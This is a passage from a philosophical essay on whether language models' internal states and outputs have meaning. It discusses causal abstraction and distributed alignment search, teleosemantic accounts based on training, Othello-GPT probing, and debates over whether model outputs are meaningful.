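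But a different circuit describes the altered network perfectly. In this circuit, the gate for B₂ outputs 1 for matching faces and also for a frown followed by a smile. If the hidden pair has the content this circuit assigns it, it represents something like "not a smile followed by a frown", and it is never wrong. This is the same difficulty as with the unit that might be a faulty dog detector or a perfect dog-or-fox detector. The network's final answer is still wrong, given what we have assumed the outputs mean, but the error could arise in the later layers, which use a correct representation of one thing as if it represented another.

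Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons why the original circuit might still give the better explanation. The network might belong to a larger system that treats its wrong answers as errors and tends to correct them, so that the original circuit is an ideal the network moves towards. Or the original circuit might be better because it is simpler, and simpler algorithms may be more useful for prediction. They conclude that misrepresentation by intermediate states seems to depend on prioritising some causal descriptions over others that may be more accurate.

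This concession is substantial because causal structure was supposed to supply the content of intermediate states, yet an apparent error can count as correct behaviour under the most accurate description of that structure. The first reason relies on a process of correction, which the altered network's present weights don't include. The second is a reason for scientists to prefer one description, but they would need a further argument to show that the network's states are therefore right or wrong.

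### Why trained networks need a rotation

The weights in this example are unusually tidy because each comparison has its own pair of units. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error. Networks trained this way tend to spread each piece of information over many units and use each unit for several purposes. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a tiny example to show how this can hide a network's causal structure.

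Their network computes "and". It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and an output above 0 counts as "true". For (1, 1), the hidden units are 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08. The output is negative for the other three inputs, so the network classifies all four correctly.

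We can test whether h₁ stands for the first input by running the network on (0, 1), which gives hidden values of −0.34 and 0.94, and replacing h₁ with 0.60, its value from the run on (1, 1). If h₁ stood for the first input, the network would now behave as if both inputs were 1 and output "true". But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". If we looked only at single units, we would conclude that this network has no separate state for its first input.

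If we first rotate the hidden values back by 20°, they equal the inputs themselves, (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. We then replace the base's first coordinate, 0, with the source's, 1. Rotating forwards again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or "true". The network did have a state for its first input, but the state was a direction across both units.

### Distributed alignment search

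In a larger network, nobody knows in advance which rotation to use. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues propose, learns one. If h_b is the activation vector for the base input and h_s the vector for the source input, the method replaces h_b with

R⁻¹(P₀Rh_b + P₁Rh_s).

R is the rotation. P₁ keeps the coordinates that are supposed to carry the variable under test and sets the others to 0, and P₀ does the reverse. R⁻¹ rotates the combined vector back, and the network continues from there. The researchers compare the network's answer with the high-level circuit's answer after the matching swap. Gradient descent then adjusts R to make the two agree more often, while the network and the circuit stay fixed.

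The measure of success is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same answer. A score of 1.00 means they always agree. Premack's task has only two possible answers, so chance would produce a score of about 0.50.

The researchers trained a three-layer network on this task, with a random vector for each object, and it answered perfectly even for vectors that were not in its training data. They then tested whether it computed the two comparisons along the way. In the first hidden layer, distributed alignment search reached accuracies of up to 1.00 for the circuit with both comparisons. A search through groups of whole units reached only 0.60, and the best alignment with single units that stayed close to the learned rotation reached 0.73. Without a rotation, the researchers would probably have concluded that the network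 did not work like the circuit.

The method did not succeed in every layer. Accuracy for the same circuit was at most 0.67 in the second hidden layer and close to chance in the third. The researchers also tested a different model of the task, in which the only intermediate variable stores the identity of the first object and all comparison happens at the end. This model also gives the right answers, but its accuracy in the first layer was only about 0.50. Two models can therefore give the same answer for every input even if one describes the network's internal processing better than the other.

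It also matters whether the state encodes the relation itself or only the related objects. The researchers searched the directions that encode "the first two objects are the same" for a smaller set that encodes the identity of the first object. They found none, with accuracies of about 0.50. They concluded that the network encodes an abstract relation and does not merely store its inputs.

A second experiment gave a different result. The researchers trained BERT to decide whether one sentence makes another true when the two differ in a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" makes it true that a man is talking to someone in a car, because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the pattern, since someone who is not in a taxi may still be in a car. In the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, the method found directions that behaved like a variable for whether one word entails the other,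 with an accuracy of 1.00. But a subset of these directions carried the identity of a single word, with an accuracy of 0.97 or more. The directions therefore seem to have represented the two words, which the model had not yet compared, rather than the entailment between them.

The BERT result shows a risk in the causal-role view. The same set of directions had a causal role that fitted "taxi entails car" perfectly, and only finer interventions revealed that the directions held the two words separately. Confidence in a claim about content based on causal role should therefore depend on how thoroughly alternative descriptions have been tested.

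Such a flexible search might also find structure that the network did not learn. To check, the researchers applied the method to networks with random weights, whose answers were no better than chance. The method could not raise the accuracy of the swaps when the hidden layer was small, but it did when the layer was many times larger than the input, because there was more random structure to exploit. The trained networks had hidden layers no wider than their inputs, so random structure is unlikely to explain the perfect score. However, the reported accuracies for Premack's task come from the same swaps that the researchers used to learn the rotation, and from the best of three attempts, so they may be somewhat too high.

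Researchers using the original method also have to choose how many dimensions to assign to each variable. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that also learns this number, and applies it to the language model Alpaca. Researchers don't expect the equation for causal abstraction to hold exactly in models of this size. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), they can be seen as looking for an approximate match. This makes the question of error more pressing, because when a swap fails to produce the predicted answer, either the model has made a mistake or the proposed algorithm is not quite the one it uses.

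After a rotation, the vehicle of a content is no longer a unit or a group of units. The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests that such vehicles could be sets of points in the space of possible activations. Geiger, Harding and Icard allow even more abstract vehicles, since their definition permits any reversible recoding of the network's states. But if there is no limit on the recoding, almost any algorithm can be mapped onto almost any network that solves the task.

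They think good explanations should also predict what a system does with new cases. If a child who has learned the task with faces can also do it with arrows pointing up and down, that supports the view that one of her states represents sameness in general. If she fails, the state at best represents sameness within a limited domain. The network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained did well by this standard, because it could compare vectors it had never encountered.

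### Where the content of the inputs and outputs comes from

Geiger, Harding and Icard explicitly set aside the question of how inputs and outputs get their content. They assume the child's perception has already registered a diamond or a smiling face, and they stipulate what the numbers in the circuit stand for. Given these assumptions, causal structure can explain a great deal about the content of internal states, but it can't replace the assumptions.

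If the contents of the inputs and outputs stay fixed, we can't choose what the hidden pair for the faces represents, because that depends on the weights around it. This weakens the third premise of the argument for idle content, that the standard could change while every formal property of the network stayed the same. But the premise is still true if the contents of the inputs and outputs can change. If the last two inputs stand for arrows instead of faces, with 1 for up and 0 for down, the hidden pair represents whether the two arrows point the same way, even though the weights are the same.

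The "same" in "same expression" depends on what the inputs stand for, as the faces do, so causal role alone doesn't determine it. Suppose that 1 still stands for a smile in the third input but stands for a frown in the fourth. The two face units are now equal when the expressions differ. If the outputs keep their meanings, the network gets every case wrong, and the two sides of the pair's causal role support different contents. Its causes suggest that equal units mean "different expressions", while its effects suggest that they mean "the same expression". If "yes" and "no" also swap meanings, the network is always right again, and the pair represents the opposite of what it did before.

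A language model's inputs and outputs are both tokens. Given that "France" names a country and "Paris" names its capital, causal role could explain why an internal state between them represents France, but not why the tokens name a country and a city.

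## The view that training sets the standard of correctness

The present causal role of a unit in an image classifier could not settle whether the unit is a dog detector that sometimes responds to foxes by mistake or a dog-or-fox detector that makes no mistakes. Its training history might settle this. Suppose that whenever the unit pushed the classifier towards "dog" for a picture of a fox during training, the training program weakened the connections responsible. The unit then has its present connections because responding to dogs reduced the classifier's errors and responding to foxes did not. If training sets the standard of correctness, the unit makes a mistake when it responds to a fox.

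Theories of this kind, which philosophers call teleosemantic, explain content by function, and most explain function by history. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped earlier animals survive and so explains why hearts still exist. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies the same reasoning to nerve cells that detect edges. Evolution kept these cells because their activity correlated with real edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there, whether or not anyone interprets it.

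### Triggering and structuring causes

Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* contains the best-known attempt to give content a causal part by this route. It depends on a distinction between two kinds of cause, which a thermostat illustrates. When a room gets cold, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, and the furnace comes on. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, which explains why the furnace came on when it did, but not why a bent strip turns on a furnace rather than a fan. The strip turns on the furnace because an electrician once ran a wire from the thermostat to the furnace, and that work is a structuring cause.

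Let C be the internal state (the bend in the strip), F the condition it indicates (cold), and M what it causes (the furnace coming on). The electrician connected this strip to the furnace because its shape varies with the temperature. So the fact that C indicates F helps explain why C causes M.

In the thermostat, this explanation depends on somebody's intentions, but learning can produce the same result without them. A young jay eats a poisonous butterfly, vomits, and from then on avoids butterflies with that pattern. A state of its visual system now stops it from striking, and acquired this effect because it had indicated something that makes jays sick. On Dretske's account, the state thereby gains the function of indicating poisonous butterflies, so it is wrong if a harmless butterfly with similar markings later triggers it.

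Dretske thought that learning could give content this role but that evolution alone could not. Instincts are wired by what similar states indicated in the animal's ancestors, whereas learning changes the wiring of the individual animal whose behaviour we want to explain. In this respect, training a neural network is more like learning than evolution.

### How gradient descent wires a state to an output

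In pre-training, a language model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text. The training program computes a loss, usually −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

Consider a single connection. Let a be the activation of some internal state, which is 1 in passages about the capital of France and 0 in all others. Let w be the weight from this state to the score of the token "Paris", so that a higher w makes "Paris" more probable when the state is active. Let p be the probability the model gives to "Paris", and let y be 1 if "Paris" comes next and 0 if it doesn't. After each passage, gradient descent changes w by

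Δw = η(y − p)a,

where η is a small positive number called the learning rate.

If the state is inactive, a is 0 and the weight w does not change. If the state is active, w rises by η(1 − p) when "Paris" comes next and falls by ηp when another token does. With η = 0.1 and p = 0.2, each "Paris" adds 0.08 and each other token subtracts 0.02. Over ten passages in which the state is active, eight of which continue with "Paris", w gains 8 × 0.08 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.60, if we ignore changes in p. On average, w stops growing when p matches the proportion of these passages that continue with "Paris". The same calculation runs backwards through the earlier layers and adjusts the weights that produce a, so training also affects when the state is active.

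In Dretske's terms, C is the active state and M is the higher score for "Paris". The current prompt is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the many training passages in which C occurred together with "Paris". An explanation of why C raises the score for "Paris" rather than "Oslo" has to include those passages.

Gradient descent calculates small improvements to one network, whereas natural selection chooses among rivals. But teleosemantic theories usually accept learning as a source of functions, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) argues that the training of language models meets the condition. This seems reasonable for a connection like w, whose value depends on what its past activity contributed. It is less plausible for patterns that were in the random starting weights and never affected the loss. Such patterns would have no function, even if a probe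 could read something from them.

The harder question is what F should be. In the equation, y records whether a token appeared, and no term refers to a city or a country. The token appeared because people wrote it, and they wrote it because most of them knew the capital of France. The state therefore correlated with a word, a widespread belief and a fact about France, and in principle its function could be to indicate any of them.

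### Two routes from training to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some states in language models are about the world itself. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions. The state must have a suitable informational relation to something in the world, and it must have acquired the function of carrying that information through a history of selection.

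Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is fairly easy to meet, because people who perceive and act in the world wrote the training text. The text links the model to the world only indirectly, but people are often linked indirectly to the things they talk about too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still talk about it because they learned about it from others. Coelho Mollo and Millière see a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony.

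The second condition is harder to meet. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a simple reason to doubt that language models meet it: both pre-training and fine-tuning train them to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they had would be about statistical relations between tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. A model's proximate function is to predict the next token, but it may do this in order to do something further, such as describe the world accurately, just as a heart contracts in order to pump blood.

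Their main argument concerns preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict people's ratings and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate their argument with a simpler method, direct preference optimisation. Judges see two answers to the same question and choose the more truthful one. If A is the answer they chose and B the one they rejected, the loss is

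−log σ(β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]).

Here π(A) is the probability the model now gives answer A, and π₀(A) is its probability before tuning. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls when A has gained more probability than B, relative to where each started. A state that helps the model tell true answers from false ones will lower the loss, so gradient descent will tend to strengthen it. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a state has the function of carrying information about the world, because success at this task depends on how things are and not just on how people write.

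Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that it would be strange if preference tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it, because it is a marginal procedure and isn't the reason language models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content. This answer is convincing, but their argument from preference tuning still doesn't show that a state has content if pre-training built it and preference tuning neither changed nor relied on it.

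### A model that learned Othello from lists of moves

The second route relies on pre-training alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about it and think it works best in narrow, rule-governed domains. They draw on research into Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in 2022.

Othello is a game for two players on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore alter many squares, so a list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3" doesn't directly show who owns which square. Li and colleagues trained the model on such lists without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They trained their main version on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. Its top prediction was illegal about once in 10,000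 times.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes had an error rate of only 1.7%. They add that a powerful probe could have recovered the list of moves from the activations and computed the position itself.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white, and let the model continue. If the model uses this state to decide what is legal, its predictions should fit the altered board. They made 1,000 such changes and counted how many moves the model wrongly included or left out. On average, its predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 2.68 moves without the intervention and 0.12 with it. Some of the altered boards were positions that no legal game could reach,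 so the model could hardly have memorised what follows from them. For these boards, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

The first probes of Othello models needed an extra layer of their own, and simple linear ones failed on more than 20% of squares. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes do work if they classify discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent instead of as black or white. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether Othello models treat two lists of moves alike when both lead to the same position. A model trained on random games did well, but one trained on championship games did badly, although it almost always chose legal moves. We should expect roughly this result if training fixes functions. Random games force a model to track the whole board, whereas strong players avoid many legal moves, so a model can predict their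 games with a less complete record of the board.

The interventions are good evidence that the board state has a causal role, and the training objective explains why the model would acquire it. It is less clear that the board is part of the world beyond the text. The program that generated the random games needed no physical board, and the list of moves in any game completely determines the position, whereas the sentences people write about France do not determine what its capital is. Someone who thinks that language models represent only patterns in text could say that an Othello position is a complicated pattern of this kind. The Othello case therefore supports the claim that predicting text can select for a model of what generates the text, but it does not show that a language model's states can be about Paris.

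### Statistics, beliefs or facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also starts from teleosemantics but reaches a different conclusion. It holds that the internal states of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together. Fine-tuning then redirects these states towards the human beliefs expressed in texts and annotators' judgements. Selection does not favour tracking the world as such in either stage.

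The two training rules partly support this challenge. The weight from the state to "Paris" stops changing when the model's probability matches the proportion of passages that continue with "Paris". If nearly every writer wrongly believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, the same rule would teach the model to answer "Sydney", and that would count as successful training. Preference tuning depends on which answer the judges chose, so if the judges share a mistake, the model does better by repeating it.

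Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, contrasts language models with animals. A frog that snaps at pellets instead of flies goes hungry, whatever anybody believes about the pellets. Over many generations, this made the presence of food the standard of correctness for frogs' detectors. A language model suffers no such penalty when it gives a false answer that its raters believe. Cojocariu concludes that the model's selection history depends for its connection to the world on the people who rate its answers.

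A reply can draw on Coelho Mollo and Millière's paper, where they distinguish the question of how a state came to have its content from the question of whether it has any. A student who learns about uranium from a textbook ends up with thoughts about uranium, not about the textbook writer's beliefs, even though the student would have picked up the writer's errors too. So relying on other people's beliefs doesn't by itself make a state be about those beliefs. The comparison is imperfect, because the student has seen rocks and metals and can connect the lesson to them. In a later post about the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that language models' complete dependence on human mediation makes them substantially different from the biological case.

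The critic can also draw a more specific argument from teleosemantics. Suppose the judges are right about 95 questions in 100. A state that tracked the facts perfectly would favour the rewarded answer 95 times, while one that tracked the judges' beliefs would favour it all 100 times. If a state's function is to carry the information that contributed to success, its function seems more likely to be tracking the judges' beliefs than tracking the facts.

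But a network has no direct access to what each judge believes. It has to predict beliefs about millions of topics, and the most efficient way may be to track the facts and then add a correction for common errors. If so, training would have kept one state because it carried information about the world and another because it carried information about people's mistakes. The same kind of explanation applies in Othello, where tracking the board was an efficient way to predict the moves. Whether large models work like this is an empirical question. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) suggests looking at cases where content and the statistics of text diverge, and common misconceptions would be an obvious place to start.

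The challenge is also weaker for systems whose success does not depend on a judge. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines images, language and records of movement. They argue that some states in these systems persist because they help the robot achieve a certain result. Whether a robot has dropped a cup, for example, does not depend on an annotator's opinion. Developers similarly train language models to write programs by running the programs against tests, although people usually decide what to test.

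Even if the challenge succeeds, the content of these states isn't idle, because a state with the function of tracking co-occurrence or belief would still have its wiring because of what it indicated, though it would be about something other than France. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously a further possibility, that the contents of such states are partly "alien" and match no human concept. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can have competence that matters in the world, including understanding, without states directed at the world.

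### A network assembled by chance

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, has no past. If content depends on history, none of his states represents anything at first, although he talks and moves exactly as Davidson would.

Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a version for language models. One model is trained in the ordinary way. Another is never trained, but its random starting weights happen to be identical to the trained model's weights. Given the same prompt, both networks compute the same activations and next-token probabilities. Every probe and interchange intervention would give the same result in both. Coelho Mollo and Millière nevertheless hold that the untrained network's states are about nothing, because no selection has given them functions and there is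 therefore no basis for counting some of its outputs as correct and others as mistaken.

In a second version, a network goes through only pre-training but happens to end up with the weights that preference tuning would have produced. On this view, its states have whatever content pre-training can give them, but lack the content that the ordinary model's states get from preference tuning. Two networks with identical weights could therefore differ in what their states represent.

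This consequence doesn't apply to ordinary copies. When a company loads a model onto thousands of servers, each copy has its weights because the original had them, and the original had them because of its training. The chance network has no such connection to any training run.

Defenders can also make the result less striking by pointing out that a duplicate would soon acquire content. On Shea's view, as Landau and Keren describe it, Swampman starts without settled content but gains it as he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. Coelho Mollo and Millière think even brief fine-tuning would begin to give the chance network's states functions. They also hold that learning from examples within a prompt can create functions without changing any weights, for instance when a user shows a model how colour words match numerical colour values. If that is right, the chance network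 could acquire some content during its first conversation.

Other philosophers base content on functions that don't depend on history. *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) examines Timothy Schroeder's theory that a state gets its function from a system that detects departures from a goal and corrects them. On such a theory, Swampman's states could have content as soon as he exists. The theory would also fit the suggestion that a network's errors are errors because a larger system tends to correct them.

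Hundertmark argues that theories of this kind face a dilemma because they rely on dispositions. If the disposition to correct a state depends on present circumstances, the state loses its content whenever the circumstances are bad. If it depends on what would happen in standard conditions, something has to determine which conditions are standard. A sugar cube in cling film is still soluble, because we assume that standard conditions don't include the film. For brains, Hundertmark thinks, design and selection most plausibly determine the standard conditions, so content depends on history after all. The dilemma seems at least as serious for a language model in use. Its weights are frozen, and often nothing corrects its internal states when they are wrong. We could appeal to how they would be corrected under standard conditions, but the natural candidate for those conditions is training.

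The chance network also shows a limit on what a selection history can explain. Hundertmark reports that critics of historical theories call the resulting content epiphenomenal, meaning it has no causal or explanatory power. The argument for idle content can be adapted to support this objection. Even if a selection history gives a network's states content of their own, that history could have been different, or absent, while every weight and activation stayed the same. If we hold the weights fixed, the history makes no difference to whether the network printed "Paris" a moment ago.

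Dretske replies that we can also ask why this state leads to "Paris" at all. For the trained network, the explanation includes what the state correlated with in the past, whereas for the chance network it is just coincidence. History does explain only how the wiring arose, but on Dretske's account, content explains behaviour by helping to explain that wiring. He would say that an explanation of behaviour should cover why the state causes the output, not just why the state occurred.

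A further objection is that the state acquires its content too late even for this. When training began, the state had no function and so, on this view, no content. The weights changed because the state correlated with certain tokens, and the state acquired its function as a result. Training continues for many steps after that, but this doesn't help much, because the change in w at each later step depends on a, p and y, and would be the same if the state had no past. Strictly speaking, then, the weights changed because of what the state indicated during training, and that same fact fixes the state's content. This is weaker than saying that the content itself is a cause, but it explains why the trained network's wiring suits what its states represent.

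## The view that speakers and users set the standard

The simplest explanation of why the token "Paris" names a city is that people use the word for a city and a language model's words inherit this meaning. Causal role and training don't easily explain it, because an account based on causal role already assumes the meanings of the model's input and output tokens, and the training rule depends only on which token comes next. Some philosophers similarly hold that people's purposes set the standard for the states inside a model, as the owners' purposes do for the drinks machine.

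### Language models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models a cultural technology that, like a library or a printing press, passes on information people already have. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this comparison into what they call bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

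On this library view, a model's words can have only derivative meaning. A word has basic meaning if it comes directly from an agent, something with beliefs, desires and intentions. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", for example, the word refers to the poet. The same word in a printed copy of the biography also refers to him, but its meaning is derivative, because it comes through a chain of causes from what the biographer wrote. Nobody has to supervise the chain, so if a loose page blew into a faulty photocopier, the accidental copies would still be about Shakespeare.

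This works well for text that a model has memorised, but models routinely produce sentences that nobody has written before. To see how such a sentence could inherit a meaning, consider a program that picks words at random from its training text and prints them in a row. Each word is a copy of a meaningful word. But Lederman and Mahowald judge that if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole would mean nothing, because only luck put its words together. They compare it to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence.

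A slightly better program takes a sentence somebody wrote and swaps each name for another name from its training text. It might turn the sentence about Shakespeare into "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful. Unlike the previous program, this one reliably preserves the grammatical structure of the original.

Grammar isn't always enough, because a grammatical sentence can still be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has to preserve intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Their rough test is how the output would vary with the training text. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. A program that chooses each word based only on the previous one does worse. It might print "Shakespeare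 wrote plays", but its choice of "plays" depends on "wrote" and has no direct connection to "Shakespeare".

### Names that nobody has used before

New names are harder for the library view to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who took part in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody had used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre before, the name can't have inherited this reference from the training text. In a second example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts and describes it. Here even the named parts did not exist when people wrote the training text.

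A defender of the library view has to find somebody else's intentions for the name to depend on. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rated the model's answers, its creators, the person who wrote the prompt and the reader. They find a problem with each:

- Models that never received human ratings also produce text that seems meaningful, and they could probably do this task too.
- One team might build a model to measure how probable sentences are, while another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the second team's model produced meaningful text.
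- A program that generates random prompts might happen to produce the request for a new name. The answer would still seem to be about Robespierre, although nobody meant anything by the prompt.
- If readers' interpretations are enough, then too many things have meaning, including the sentence that the wind wrote in the sand.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give a more careful version of the proposal about readers. They would interpret an output in the way that gives the reader the most knowledge. This probably excludes random marks made by the wind, because nobody learns anything from them. Lederman and Mahowald reply with an imaginary frog that croaks only on nights before rain and whose croak happens to sound like "rain". A listener could use the croak to forecast the weather, but it isn't an English word.

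Each of these cases removes only one source of intentions. A defender could say that a new name needs just one suitable source, and that different people provide it in different cases. The randomly generated prompt, for instance, goes to a model that somebody built to answer questions. To rule out this reply, we would need a model with no raters, no plan to build a chatbot, no deliberate prompt and no reader. It is much less clear that "Marion Starlight" would refer to anyone in that case.

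Lederman and Mahowald suggest another solution, which gives up the library view. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it does. A good explanation of this kind makes accurate predictions across many situations and is easy to use. Explaining a falling apple by its desire to fall fails this test, because we can't say independently when the apple will have the desire. If a language model passes this test, it can introduce a name much as a novelist does. They claim that interpretationism would solve the problem, but don't claim to have shown that it is true.

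### Reference through chains of use

Many philosophers think that people also refer to things they know little about. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* cites Saul Kripke's example of someone who refers to Einstein by name but whose only belief about him, a false one, is that he invented the atomic bomb. On Kripke's account, the name refers to Einstein because a chain of speakers links this use to the occasion when someone first gave him the name. Such theories are called externalist because they make reference depend on facts outside the speaker's mind.

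Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied externalism to language models in 2024. In an example based on theirs, Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. In fact, Gödel proved it. When Lucy repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano, so she must have referred to him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can refer to Peano in the same way. The words a model receives already have a history of meaningful use, even if, as critics say, the model has access only to their forms.

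Cappelen and Dever think theories of meaning need adjusting before we apply them to machines, because philosophers designed these theories for humans. They propose that a system can denote whatever object is the dominant causal source of a set of information it received in training. If most of the information a model associates with "Peano" came, through many writers, from Peano himself, the name refers to him, even if much of the information is wrong.

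Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion through two older theories. On Gareth Evans's account, a name belongs to a practice in a community. People who knew Aristotle could add to the information associated with his name, but everyone today can only pick it up and pass it on. Language models are limited in this way with every name they use. Ruth Millikan's theory explains a word's meaning by the purpose that led people to keep reproducing it, so a speaker needn't be in any particular mental state each time they use the word. Grindrod argues that this purpose helps explain why a model prints a word, whereas an ant crawling over a beach traces one only by coincidence.

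### The argument that the outputs mean nothing

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, by Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye, challenges all of these views. It argues that an output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it has certain intentions, and that language models can't have those intentions.

To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying kind of bat, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is the kind used in sports. Most people would judge that Sita said something false, although her sentence would be true with the other meaning of "bat". Her intention therefore seems to determine what she said. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that this applies to every word, because any string of letters could have infinitely many meanings, so a speaker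 has to connect it to the conventions of a particular language.

The intention doesn't have to be a conscious plan. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept causes her to speak, she implicitly intends to talk about the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons why a language model can't have even implicit intentions of this kind. The program that divides text into tokens picks out common strings of characters, which often aren't units of meaning. The word "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. A transformer can also process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words.

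The claim about "bat" is true only of the vector that enters the first layer. Attention heads then add information from earlier words, so the vector at "bat" can differ between a passage about caves and one about cricket, and this difference could affect which words the model prints next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that even these vectors have infinitely many possible interpretations. But then their second premise depends on whether anything gives a model's internal states their content. If a model had a state that represented flying mammals, and this state caused it to print "bat", the model would have much of what they require for an implicit intention.

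Their answer to the externalists begins with Kripke's condition that a speaker who borrows a name's reference must intend to use the name as others did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that there may be such a condition, but they think the intention must be very undemanding, perhaps just an intention to belong to a linguistic community. They see no clear argument that language models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that an intention this general wouldn't select one meaning of "bat" over the other.

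They raise a related problem for Cappelen and Dever. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has only one initial vector for the name. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source of the information that goes with it, then a chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This objection is serious for a rule that assigns one referent to each name, but less so if the rule can take account of the conversation, which usually makes clear which Muhammad the chatbot is discussing.

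Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't deny that people learn things from chatbots. If a model's answer to a question about flying mammals includes the word "bats", readers assume that the word means the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. In effect, readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result ersatz meaning and think the library view gives us nothing more.

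Hattiangadi and Schoubye use an imaginary language called English* in their argument against the library view. English* has the same grammar as English and produces text with the same statistics, but its words mean entirely different things. A model trained on English* would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English and would print the same sentences. They conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to intelligibility.

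The English* example doesn't seem to refute the library view. It changes what the text means, but the text and the output of a model trained on it are still intelligible to people who speak English*. Similarly, a photocopier responds only to patterns of ink and would make the same copy if the words on a page had different meanings, but the copy would still inherit whatever meaning the page had. The example does show, however, that the meaning of a model's words can depend on facts that make no difference to its weights.

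### From the words to the states inside

A machine can produce meaningful output without having meaningful internal states. A photocopier uses patterns of electric charge to copy a page about Shakespeare, but we have no reason to say that any of those patterns represents Shakespeare. Similarly, the word "Paris" in a model's answer could refer to the city because of how people use it, even if no state in the model represented anything.

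*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) describes two models that learn from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the connection between slamming and doors, while the other has wrongly associated doors with Benny. Søgaard objects that an externalist has no reason to say that the first model understands the language better, because both have the same causal connection to what people wrote. This is a good objection to externalism as a theory of understanding or of internal states, but a much weaker objection to the claim that the word "door" means the same thing in both outputs.

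Something else must therefore connect the meaning of the words to the content of internal states. This could be causal role, which gives intermediate states content once the inputs and outputs have theirs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in the opposite direction, that a system must have suitable internal states before its outputs can mean anything. A third possibility is to look at what people use the whole system for and work out what each component contributes to that use.

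### Functions that come from use

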